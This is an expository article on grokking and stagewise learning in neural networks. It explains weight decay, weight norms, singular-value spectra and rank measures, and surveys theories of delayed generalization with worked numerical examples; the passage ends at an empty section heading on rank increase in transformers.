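# Weight norms and weight spectra during grokking and stagewise learning

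## Grokking, weight norms and weight spectra: the basic quantities

Grokking is a delay in how some neural networks learn. Training adjusts a network's weights, a large set of numbers, until the network reproduces the answers in its training examples. Its accuracy on unseen examples normally improves during this process. When a network groks, it fits the training examples early but keeps failing on unseen ones for thousands more steps. It then starts getting them right, often quite abruptly, with no change to the data or training procedure. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking* after observing it in small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) trained on tables of operations such as division modulo 97.

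Accuracy curves show almost nothing during the delay, so researchers have turned to the weights. They summarize the weights with a few numbers that measure their overall size, how many directions they use and how unevenly, and how far they have moved since training began. These numbers are appealing largely because they take little computation and need no test data. But they also depend on the training settings, especially weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Weight decay may therefore change a number just as the network generalizes (gets unseen examples right), even if the change has nothing to do with generalization.

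### A standard run

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example of grokking. The paper trains a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and output the remainder after division by 113. Of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830 (30%) form the training set and the rest form the test set. Each training step uses the whole training set, and training runs for 40,000 steps. Training accuracy quickly reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays low until around step 10,000 and then climbs to nearly 100%.

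They also analyzed the trained network and found that it places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation, which let them measure how much of this method was present at earlier steps. Up to about step 1,400, the network memorizes. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, it builds the rotation method, with no visible effect on the test loss (the measure of error on the test questions). From 9,400 to 14,000, it loses the memorized answers, and test performance jumps only then. Because the jump comes so late, a statistic that changes at step 5,000 moves before the test curve does, but after the network has already spent about 3,600 steps building the rotation method.

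The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For one task, composing rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rise more or less together. Papers date memorization and generalization by accuracy thresholds. For instance, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) uses the first step with training accuracy of at least 99% as the memorization time and the first step with test accuracy of at least 90% as the grokking time.

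Stagewise learning is a broader pattern than grokking, in which a network improves in bursts separated by plateaus. It can occur without a gap between training and test performance, since the training loss itself may fall in steps. *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that when networks start from small weights, the loss typically begins on a plateau, drops steeply, then reaches a second plateau. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) traces the idea of stagewise learning back to work from 1996.

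### AdamW and weight decay

An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, into a change of the weights. Most grokking experiments use AdamW. For each weight it keeps a running mean m of recent gradients and a running mean v of their squares. Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, a study of 512 small networks on the same addition task, writes the update for a weight θ essentially as

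θ → (1 − ηλ) θ − η m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, λ the decay coefficient and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The right-hand term is the learning: each weight moves by its average gradient divided by the typical size of that gradient. The factor 1 − ηλ is the weight decay.

In the standard run η is 0.001 and λ is 1, so weight decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step. A weight that gets no gradient updates halves every 693 steps, and less than a ten-thousandth of it remains after 10,000 steps, which is roughly the length of the delay. The weights that are still large at grokking are therefore those that gradient updates have maintained.

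An older way to keep weights small is to add a penalty on their squared size to the loss. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly, once the coefficients match. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the two differ under Adam. Adam divides the whole gradient, including the penalty's part, by the typical gradient size, so weights with large gradients shrink less than others. AdamW instead shrinks every weight by the same fraction, separately from the gradient. Loshchilov and Hutter did not multiply the coefficient by the base learning rate, but PyTorch does, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) points out. The standard run's "weight decay of 1" is therefore 0.001 in the original notation, and the product ηλ is the safe quantity to compare across papers.

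Weight decay has more influence on a network's weights once the network has fit its training set. Kim (2026) derives this effect exactly for linear models in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*. Moving the weights in some directions doesn't change the training predictions, so after fitting, only weight decay acts along those directions. Weight decay would therefore shrink the weights somewhat after memorization, whatever happens to test accuracy.

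### Norm, spectrum and three kinds of rank

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights, taken over the whole network unless a layer is specified. Truong and colleagues sum over the embedding, hidden and output matrices of their network. Nanda and colleagues plot the sum of squares without the root, so a halving on their curve is a 29% fall in the norm. The norm became a candidate explanation for grokking with *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). They plotted loss against weight norm and found that the training loss typically traces an L and the test loss a U. 
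Almost any norm above a certain size allows the network to fit the training set, but only a middle range gives low test loss. A network that starts with a large norm can fit its training data at that norm, but the norm then has to fall to the middle range before the network generalizes.

To describe how the weights are arranged, which the norm does not measure, one decomposes each weight matrix into independent channels. Each channel takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a strength, and sends the result along one direction in the output. The strengths are the singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and together they form the spectrum of the matrix. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries, so the norm of a matrix can be computed from its spectrum, as can the rank measures below.

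The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) note in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that a tiny perturbation can change the rank, which makes it nearly useless for trained weights. Three substitutes are common.

- Numerical rank is the number of singular values above a chosen threshold. The choice matters. Matlab's default threshold scales with the largest singular value, while *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), a study of language-model training, uses a fixed cutoff.
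- Stable rank is the sum of squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It lies between 1 and the textbook rank.
- Effective rank comes from Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*. Divide each singular value by their sum, so that the results pₖ add up to one; compute the entropy H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which measures how evenly they are spread; and take exp(H). The answer is 1 when a single channel carries everything and equals the textbook rank when all active channels are equally strong. Some papers normalize the squared values instead, which gives a smaller number.

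The names of these rank measures overlap, so it helps to check the formulas before comparing two papers. *Sampling from large matrices*, an early source for the stable-rank ratio, calls it "numerical rank", and Ipsen and Saibaba note that others have called it "effective rank".

### A worked spectrum

A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 has Frobenius norm √(16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = √22 ≈ 4.69 and stable rank 22/16 = 1.375. Dividing the singular values by their sum, 8, gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the exponential of their entropy is about 3.36. Normalizing the squared singular values instead gives about 2.28. All four singular values exceed a cutoff of 0.75, so the numerical rank is 4. The table shows how three changes affect these figures.

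| Singular values | Norm | Numerical rank (cutoff 0.75) | Stable rank | Effective rank | Effective rank (squares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4.69 | 4 | 1.375 | 3.36 | 2.28 |
| 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 (all halved) | 2.35 | 2 | 1.375 | 3.36 | 2.28 |
| 4, 2, 0.5, 0.5 (weak pair halved) | 4.53 | 2 | 1.28 | 2.87 | 1.86 |
| 8, 2, 1, 1 (strongest doubled) | 8.37 | 4 | 1.09 | 2.67 | 1.44 |

Halving every weight halves the norm but doesn't change the stable and effective ranks, which are scale-free because they depend only on the ratios between singular values. When no gradient is acting, weight decay only shrinks the weights uniformly, so it changes the norm without affecting any scale-free statistic. Numerical rank is scale-free only if its threshold scales with the matrix. With a fixed threshold, as here, uniform shrinkage alone cuts the numerical rank from 4 to 2, which could be misread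 as the network losing half its directions.

Weight decay can affect even the scale-free measures. During training, decay acts together with the gradient, which rebuilds some channels and lets others fade. The third row imitates this by keeping the strong channels at full strength and halving the weak pair. The norm falls by only 3%, while the effective rank drops by 15%. So weight decay can lower rank, but only when the gradient maintains some channels more than others, and which channels it maintains may or may not be related to generalization.

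The last row shows how stable rank can mislead. It falls almost to its minimum only because one channel has grown, even though no channel has weakened and the norm has gone up. Effective rank falls much less. The gap can be large. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of 2 and an effective rank of about 89. *ER-LoRA* (2025) states that stable rank never exceeds effective rank. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) examines how far a matrix can be compressed, and prefers effective rank because stable rank can be near 1 while many directions are active.

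### The random baseline and the accumulated update

An untrained matrix already has a spread of singular values. If an M × N matrix (N ≤ M) has independent random entries with variance 1/M, then for large matrices the Marchenko-Pastur law confines the squared singular values to the range from (1 − √(N/M))² to (1 + √(N/M))² (*Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, 2024). Researchers usually treat values inside this range as noise and values outside it as learned structure. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) does this, and *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) applies the same interpretation to transformers. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) found that even after training, most singular values still follow a slightly modified version of the law, and a few large ones contain the learned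 information. After *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applied the same theory to network weights, work on heavy-tailed spectra grew out of it. This work fits an exponent called alpha to the large singular values.

The baseline helps in interpreting rank curves. For a square random matrix, the squared singular values average 1 and have an upper edge of 4, so a 256 × 256 layer starts with a stable rank of about 64. Lee instead initializes the networks with random orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all equal, so the hidden layers start at 256. Their mean stable rank then falls to about 6 or 7 by step 4,000. Much of the apparent drop comes from the starting point, so the level a curve reaches deserves more attention than how far it falls.

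The accumulated update is the current weights minus the initial weights, or equivalently the sum of all the steps so far; *InRank* (2023) defines it this way under the name "cumulative weight updates". Its norm is the distance from initialization, and its spectrum and rank can be measured too. *Beyond Perplexity* applies the same measures to a different quantity, the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The accumulated update still includes the effect of weight decay. If decay alone halves a matrix, the accumulated update is minus one half of the initial weights, so the distance from initialization has grown from zero to half the initial norm without the network learning anything.

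### Four questions for a marker

A statistic is called a marker of generalization here if it changes before or when the model generalizes, and does not change that way in runs that fail to generalize. Almost any statistic that changes during a successful run can look like a marker. Four questions make the test stricter.

A statistic can change before, at or after the jump in test accuracy, so its timing has to be checked. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that in transformers trained on a bracket-matching task, the gap between the two largest singular values of an attention matrix grew from 0.03 at the start to as much as 1.89 at the end. In control runs without weight decay, it never passed 0.14. The gap was still small at the step where the networks grokked and grew mostly afterwards, and the paper treats it as a consequence of grokking under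 continued decay. A comparison of only the first and last checkpoints would miss this timing and make the gap look like an excellent marker.

Weight decay can lower the norm even when the network fails to generalize. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) varied the decay coefficient for addition modulo 97, with ten runs at each setting. At a coefficient of 2, the paper's norm measure was 599 when the networks had memorized the training set, well below the 970 at which the runs at 0.3 finished. Yet only three of the runs at 2 grokked, while all ten at 0.3 did. The runs at 5 are weaker evidence. None of them grokked, and their norm measure ended at 232, below the final 266 of the runs at 1, which all grokked, at step 2,100 on average. But the paper lists no norm at memorization for the runs at 5, which suggests that those networks never fit the training set at all.

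The cleanest comparison is with networks that fit the data under identical settings but never generalize. Lee reports 14 such networks out of 512, with test accuracy that never rises above 3%. Another option is to train on random labels, which leave nothing to generalize. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training on random labels leads to high-rank weights, while training on true labels leads to much lower rank. This supports rank as a marker of generalization, but not decisively, because random labels also give the network more to store, which might raise the rank on its own.

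Some networks generalize without weight decay, so we can check whether the change still appears in them. The best-known curve in Power and colleagues, where training accuracy is nearly perfect within 1,000 steps and test accuracy catches up near step 1,000,000, came from Adam with no decay. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that such a delay can happen without decay in a simplified model. The network quickly fits the training labels with irrelevant features and only slowly picks up the weak feature that determines the answer. In this model, too much decay prevents the network from ever reaching the target accuracy. However, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular addition without decay or some other regularization, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found neither grokking nor low-rank weights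 when decay was too weak. These results are compatible, since the tasks and training lengths differ. Adam can also produce slingshots, cycles of norm growth and loss spikes that may partly act as regularization. But where decay, low rank and generalization always occur together, separating them requires a run that generalizes without decay, not more measurements of the same runs.

The last question is whether forcing the statistic to change alters generalization. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) pushes rank down with an explicit penalty but concedes that it has not established a causal link, since a rank collapse that comes before generalization need not cause it. Truong and colleagues intervene more directly by rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. Their networks grokked at every norm they were held at, but later at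 higher norms. This is good evidence that the size of the norm affects the delay. It is also evidence against the falling norm as a marker, because these networks generalized even though their norm could not fall.

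## What theory predicts about the weight norm

During training, the loss pushes the norm of a classifier's weights up, because larger weights make correct answers more confident, and weight decay pulls it down. Most theories of grokking start from these two forces. They differ on why a network with smaller weights should do better on unseen examples, and therefore on what a falling norm indicates.

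### Growth without weight decay

Most grokking experiments use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. That probability can approach 1 but never reaches it, so once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs always lowers the loss further. No finite set of weights therefore minimizes the loss.

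Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow in a linear classifier, which takes the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. They assume that some weight vector classifies all the training data correctly (the data are "separable"), that the loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does, and that training uses plain gradient descent with a small enough learning rate. The weight vector at step t is then

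w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, the one whose decision boundary leaves the widest gap to the nearest training example.

The logarithm already appears with a single training example. If r is the norm and γ is the margin per unit of norm, the loss is e^(−γr). Gradient descent then increases r at the rate γe^(−γr), which gives r ≈ (log t)/γ plus a constant, so each further unit of norm takes about e^γ times as long as the last. With many examples, the same exponential means that once the weights are large, the examples closest to the boundary supply nearly all of the gradient and therefore determine the boundary's direction. The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction falls only as 1/log t. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023)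 extends this rate to large constant learning rates.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, without regularization. The norm of its last layer grew roughly logarithmically, from 13.6 after 50 passes through the data to 16.5 after 100, 25.9 after 2,000 and 27.5 after 4,000. Over the same period the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the held-out loss more than doubled, because larger weights increase the probability the network assigns to its remaining wrong answers. This is not a case of grokking, because most of the improvement in error came before the network had fit its training set. From pass 400 to the end, the error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%.

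The growth is slower still for deeper networks. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, such as L-layer ReLU networks without bias terms. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, the norm grows as (log t)^(1/L). Going from a thousand to a million steps doubles log t, so at this rate the norm of a three-layer network would grow by about 26%. The direction of the weights again tends towards a large margin, but Lyu and Li prove only that it approaches points satisfying the first-order conditions for a maximum, where the margin may not be the largest possible.

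*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard bounds link large margins to low test error. A network could therefore in principle generalize late while its norm only rises, and some networks do grok this way. But the norm grows on any separable training set, whether or not the maximum-margin solution generalizes well, so the growth does not show that the network generalizes. In practice, rounding error can halt the growth, and Soudry and colleagues show that Adam, the basis of the optimizer in most grokking experiments, can move the weights in a different direction from gradient descent.

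Regression with squared error behaves differently because the loss reaches zero at finite weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts regression, which has a flat set of exact solutions at finite norm, with separable classification, where only the limiting direction is meaningful. Several of the proofs about weight decay below cover only regression.

### Shrinkage under weight decay

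Suppose the network has fit its training set so well that the loss gradient is negligible. Each AdamW step then just multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. Starting from a norm w₀, the norm after t steps is

w(t) = w₀(1 − ηλ)^t ≈ w₀ e^(−ηλt),

and the time to reach a target norm w_c is

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ).

In the standard run (η = 0.001, λ = 1), the weights halve every 693 steps and fall tenfold in about 2,300. The time they take to reach a given norm depends much less on the starting norm than on the decay rate. Doubling the starting norm adds 693 steps, while halving the decay coefficient doubles the total time.

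This formula cannot account for the full delay in the standard modular-addition run. About 8,600 steps pass between memorization and the rise in test accuracy. If the weights shrank without interruption for that long, the norm would fall by a factor of about 5,400 and the network would compute almost nothing. Long before that, the outputs become less confident, and the loss gradient grows again until it balances weight decay. The formula gives only the time the norm takes to reach that balance, so what happens afterward needs a separate explanation.

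### The L and U curves

*Omnigrok* bases its account of grokking on the shrinkage formula. Liu and colleagues minimize the training loss at a fixed norm, rescaling the weights to that norm after every step, and record the final training and test loss. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped and the test loss is U-shaped. They call the middle range of norms, where the test loss is low, the Goldilocks zone, and write w_c for its typical norm. If a network starts well above w_c, only weight decay changes its weights once it has fit the training set, so the delay before it generalizes is the time the norm takes to shrink to about w_c. A network that starts below w_c generalizes without delay.

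They first tested this by training a "student" network to imitate a fixed "teacher" with the same architecture, which had five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and five outputs. There were 100 training and 100 test examples, and a prediction counted as correct if its error was below 0.01. The test loss was lowest when the student's norm was about the standard initial norm. Students that started at half the standard norm generalized quickly at every weight decay setting. Students that started at twice the standard norm never generalized without decay. They generalized late with a decay coefficient of 0.03 and much sooner with a coefficient of 1. Between these coefficients, the time to 95% training accuracy stayed the same, while the time to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the decay. These delays are plausible because, at their learning rate of 0.0003, AdamW-style decay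 would halve the norm in about 77,000 steps at 0.03 and 2,300 steps at 1, and the runs lasted 100,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues then induced grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where networks normally generalize at once. They cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000, enlarged the initial weights and trained a three-layer network with squared error. The network fit the training images quickly and improved on the test images much later. With initial weights nine times the standard size, the inverse relation between generalization time and weight decay held for decay coefficients between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than the relation predicts, which they attributed to some implicit regularization. With cross-entropy, they needed initial weights 100 times the standard size and only 200 training images, and test accuracy stayed at 30–40%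 before rising to about 75%.

Modular addition is harder to explain this way, because transformers grok it from a standard initialization. The norm first rises, peaks while the network is overfitting, and ends below its initial value once the network generalizes. Liu and colleagues explain this by letting w_c depend on how the network represents the numbers. For addition modulo p, the later layers have to learn on the order of p² separate answers if the representation is disordered, but only about p if it is orderly. The initial norm is thus about right for memorizing but too large for the general rule. In a simplified model, weight decay first shrinks the norm until the training loss counteracts it. The network then moves slowly along the boundary where the two balance, while its representation improves. Both phases take time inversely proportional to ηλ. In their transformer, the inverse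 relation held across about two orders of magnitude, with a different constant for each random seed. When they started the transformer at 0.8 times the standard norm and held the norm there, training and test accuracy rose nearly together.

The inverse relation is good evidence that weight decay drives the delay, but weak evidence for a special norm, because any process driven by weight decay runs at a speed proportional to ηλ, whatever it does to the network. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that when scaling a network's weights only scales its output, every classifier available at one norm is available at all others. In such a network, the explanation for the U curve has to involve which solution training finds, not what the network can represent. Truong and colleagues held networks at fixed norms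 and saw grokking at every norm they tried, which rules out a single threshold that the norm must cross, at least in their setting.

### Why smaller weights might generalize

Lyu and colleagues prove that the way a network learns can change sharply during training. Their theorem covers smooth networks with the scaling property above, whose initial weights are a fixed vector multiplied by a large factor α, whose initial output is zero, and whose weight decay λ is small. They treat gradient descent as a continuous flow, so λ is a rate of decay per unit of time. When the weights are large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the training set. The weights therefore stay close to αe^(−λt) times the fixed vector, shrinking with little change of direction, and the network acts as a linear model on fixed features determined by its initialization. Just after time (log α)/λ, the weights are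 too small for this to work, and the network has to learn new features. It then moves quickly to a solution satisfying the conditions for maximum margin, or for minimum norm in regression. The timing matches the shrinkage formula, and the theorem adds a reason for the jump and a proof that it is sharp.

The experiment trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97, although the theory's smoothness assumption excludes ReLU networks. With a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.0001, training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped after roughly ten times as many steps. The decay timescale for these settings, 1/(ηλ), is five million steps, which is the same order of magnitude as the delay. Larger initial weights lengthened the delay, as predicted. Without weight decay, the network still generalized eventually, but gradually.

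The same theory predicts the opposite of grokking for some tasks. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification task in which the early solution generalizes but the late one does not, so test accuracy starts out perfect and later collapses. They call this "misgrokking". Weight decay acts on the weights in the same way as it does in grokking.

A second group of results does not require large initial weights. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove that training splits into two phases as weight decay λ tends to zero. The weights first move to the set that minimizes the training loss, as if there were no decay. Then, over times of order 1/λ, they drift along this set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. The proof assumes a smooth loss, a set of minima without sharp corners, and weights that stay bounded when there is no decay. The last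 condition excludes cross-entropy on separable data, where the norm would grow forever. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reaches much the same result for smooth networks with squared error and at least as many weights as training outputs to fit. Close to the zero-loss set, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to the set, so the loss keeps the weights on it while decay moves them along it.

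Musat illustrates this with a model that has only two weights and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its single training example is 1 + 1 = 2, and the weights start at (−1, 1). Training quickly moves them to about (0, 2), which fits the example but is not addition. Weight decay then moves them along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about (1, 1), which is addition. The norm rises from 1.41 to 2, then falls back to 1.41. For test inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the mean squared test error along that line is the squared norm minus 2, so here the norm fully determines how well the model generalizes.

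But this works only because addition is the smallest-norm rule that fits. If the intended rule had been "double the second number", the same training example would have produced the same path and the same norm curve, but the test error would have risen from 0 to 2. Boursier and colleagues state that their theorem does not by itself imply any improvement on test data. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, credit Xu and colleagues with proving the full sequence of an early fit to the training data, a long period of failure on test data and a late improvement, but only for linear regression. Kur, Rugina and colleagues also show that test error can depend heavily on which norm training minimizes. In one construction with a sparse target (few nonzero weights), every solution fits the training data exactly, yet a slight change in the norm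 raises the test error from zero to that of a model that always predicts zero.

The evidence from nonlinear networks is more encouraging. Musat trained small networks on modular addition with squared error and found that their updates matched the predicted norm-reducing direction best during grokking. In a simulation of addition modulo 37 that kept the training loss at exactly zero, test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000. Boursier and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. *Omnigrok* contains an apparent counterexample, a network that predicted a property of molecules and started at three times the standard norm. Its test loss dropped sharply near step 10,000 with weight decay set to zero. However, it was trained with Adam, which the theorem does not cover.

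For cross-entropy, the most developed explanation is circuit efficiency. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) treat a network as a mixture of two circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally large logits (the raw scores for each answer) with a smaller norm. They argue that grokking follows if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. Adding weight decay to the one-example model above shows the effect on the norm r, which stops growing where γe^(−γr) = λr. With λ = 0.001 and γ = 1, this happens at r ≈ 5.2. If the network finds a solution with twice the margin per unit of norm (γ = 2), the balance moves to r ≈ 3.2, even though the margin rises from 5.2 to 6.4.

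The theory also predicts that there should be a critical dataset size below which memorizing requires less norm than generalizing, because the norm needed to memorize grows with every added example, while a general rule needs the same norm for any number of them. Varma and colleagues confirmed both trends on addition modulo 113, using random labels to get networks that only memorize. They then took networks that had grokked and continued training them on a small part of the data. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell to near zero, and the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay. This "ungrokking" supports the theory more strongly than another fit to known curves would, because it was a new prediction. It also implies that the norm can fall as generalization disappears, since memorizing so few examples requires less norm. The account depends on weight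 decay, and Varma and colleagues suppose that some implicit regularization takes its place in networks that grok without it.

### Where the norm should peak

The theories make different predictions about the order of the norm peak and the jump in test accuracy.

| Account | Conditions | Norm around the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Soudry and colleagues; Lyu and Li | Separable data, no decay | Keeps rising, with no peak |
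| Liu and colleagues | Norm starts, or rises during overfitting, above the good range | Peaks first; the jump comes when the norm reaches the good range |
| Lyu and colleagues | Very large initial weights, small decay | Highest at the start; falls by a factor of about α before the jump |
| Boursier and colleagues; Musat | Finite-norm solutions, vanishing decay | Peaks by the end of fitting, then only falls; the jump can come anywhere in the fall, or never |
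| Varma and colleagues | Decay, and a generalizing circuit that is slower but more efficient | Falls while the generalizing circuit takes over, so during the jump |

All the accounts that include decay allow the norm to peak before the jump, so a peak is little help in distinguishing them. The plateau before the jump is more informative, because pure shrinkage requires the norm to fall substantially there. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, measured the norm in 30 networks learning whether two integers are both even or both odd. Throughout the plateau, it stayed within about 4% of its value at the moment of fitting. They also briefly raised or lowered weight decay. Early in the plateau the effects were erratic, but later, while test accuracy was still at chance, stronger decay consistently brought generalization forward and weaker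 decay delayed it. Decay therefore controlled how soon the networks generalized, even though their total norm hardly changed. Lin and Wang interpret this as drift along the zero-loss set. That is possible if the drift mostly rearranges the weights, but the total norm would then be a poor measure of the drift that is supposed to minimize it.

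## What theory predicts about rank

In Lin and Wang's runs, the total norm barely changed during the plateau, so if weight decay was preparing the networks to generalize, it must have been changing how the weights were arranged. Rank is the simplest summary of that arrangement. Theory makes two predictions about rank that seem to conflict. When a network starts from small weights, its rank should rise one step at a time as it fits its data, while weight decay should lower rank.

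### Learning one direction at a time

The prediction of rising rank goes back to *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013). They studied a linear network with two weight matrices, which multiplies its input by the product of the two. They trained it with squared error on uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Everything the network can learn is then contained in the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. Each singular value s of this matrix measures how strongly one input direction predicts one output direction.

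Consider a single such direction. If the first layer transmits it with strength a and the second with strength b, the network as a whole transmits it with strength u = ab. Gradient descent with small steps changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weight as a factor, so when both are tiny, both grow slowly. If they start equal, the two equations combine into

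du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where a unit of time is one over the learning rate. From a small starting value u₀, the strength u follows an S-shaped curve up to s and is halfway there at

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s).

If two directions have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the network has half-learned the stronger one at time ln(3999)/8 ≈ 1.04 and the weaker one at time ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45. The table shows both over time, with the loss defined as half the sum of squared errors.

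| Time | Stronger direction | Weaker direction | Loss | Numerical rank (cutoff 0.1) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.003 | 8.28 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 3.5 | 4.00 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 2 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 2 | 1.65 |

The loss falls in two steps, and the numerical rank rises by one at each step. The effective rank starts at its maximum because the two strengths, though tiny, are equal. It then drops almost to 1 and climbs back. The theory therefore predicts a staircase in numerical rank with a fixed cutoff, but not in a scale-free measure such as effective rank.

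The steps depend on a small starting value. Lowering it to a millionth moves the half-learned times to 1.90 and 6.91 but barely changes how long the rises take, so the plateaus take up a larger share of training. If both directions start at 0.5, the weaker one is already half-learned at the start and the steps disappear. The steps also depend on depth. A network with a single weight matrix would obey du/dt = s − u and half-learn both directions at the same time, about 0.69.

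Saxe and colleagues assumed that the initial weights line up with the singular directions of the data. In simulations, the formula still gave a reasonable approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights, and for a network with a tanh nonlinearity on the same task. They cautioned that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

The strengths in the equation come from the training set, and no other term depends on unseen examples. In a finite sample, even random labels correlate somewhat with the inputs, and a network would learn those accidental correlations in the same stepwise way. A rising rank therefore indicates that the network is fitting something, whether or not it generalizes.

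### Greedy low-rank learning

Rank matters for generalization in matrix completion, where the task is to fill in a table's missing entries from the known ones. Many tables agree with the known entries, but if the true table has low rank, a method that finds the lowest-rank table that fits them has a good chance of getting the missing entries right.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, analyzed a network that represents a matrix as a product UUᵀ. They argued that gradient descent starting from vanishingly small weights amounts to greedy low-rank learning. This procedure first finds the best rank-one matrix it can reach. If that matrix doesn't minimize the loss, the procedure adds a tiny component along the direction in which the loss falls fastest, trains again at rank two, and continues in this way until it fits the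 data. When the training data include every entry of the matrix, the procedure reduces to the equation above.

Li and colleagues also constructed a counterexample to an earlier conjecture that gradient descent from tiny weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). They cite Razin and Cohen, who found matrix-completion problems in which the rank falls during training while every norm grows without limit. So norm and rank can move in opposite directions even in very simple models.

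The plateaus correspond to saddles, points where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. In the example with strengths 4 and 1, the network starts near the saddle at (0, 0), moves to the one at (4, 0), and ends at the minimum (4, 1). In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured that deep linear networks with very small initial weights always train this way, passing saddles of increasing rank. They proved only the first move, from the origin to a rank-one saddle. Their proof shows that this move happens with probability 1 in networks of up to three layers and with probability at least one half in deeper ones. They had simulations for the later moves, including one in which a four-layer network passed through three plateaus while fitting a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3. They note that Li and colleagues also proved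 the first step and made an assumption about the rest.

Jacot and colleagues also found no bias toward low rank in wide networks with larger initial weights, where training starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle. The greedy behaviour may still be relevant to practical networks, since Li and colleagues proved that with three or more layers, the initial weights do not have to be as small for it to occur.

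Nonlinear networks are harder to analyze. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks treated them as equivalent to linear ones, although experiments had already shown several plateaus in ReLU networks. It analyzes the escape from the first saddle and again finds a bias towards low rank.

### Gradual rank increase in transformers

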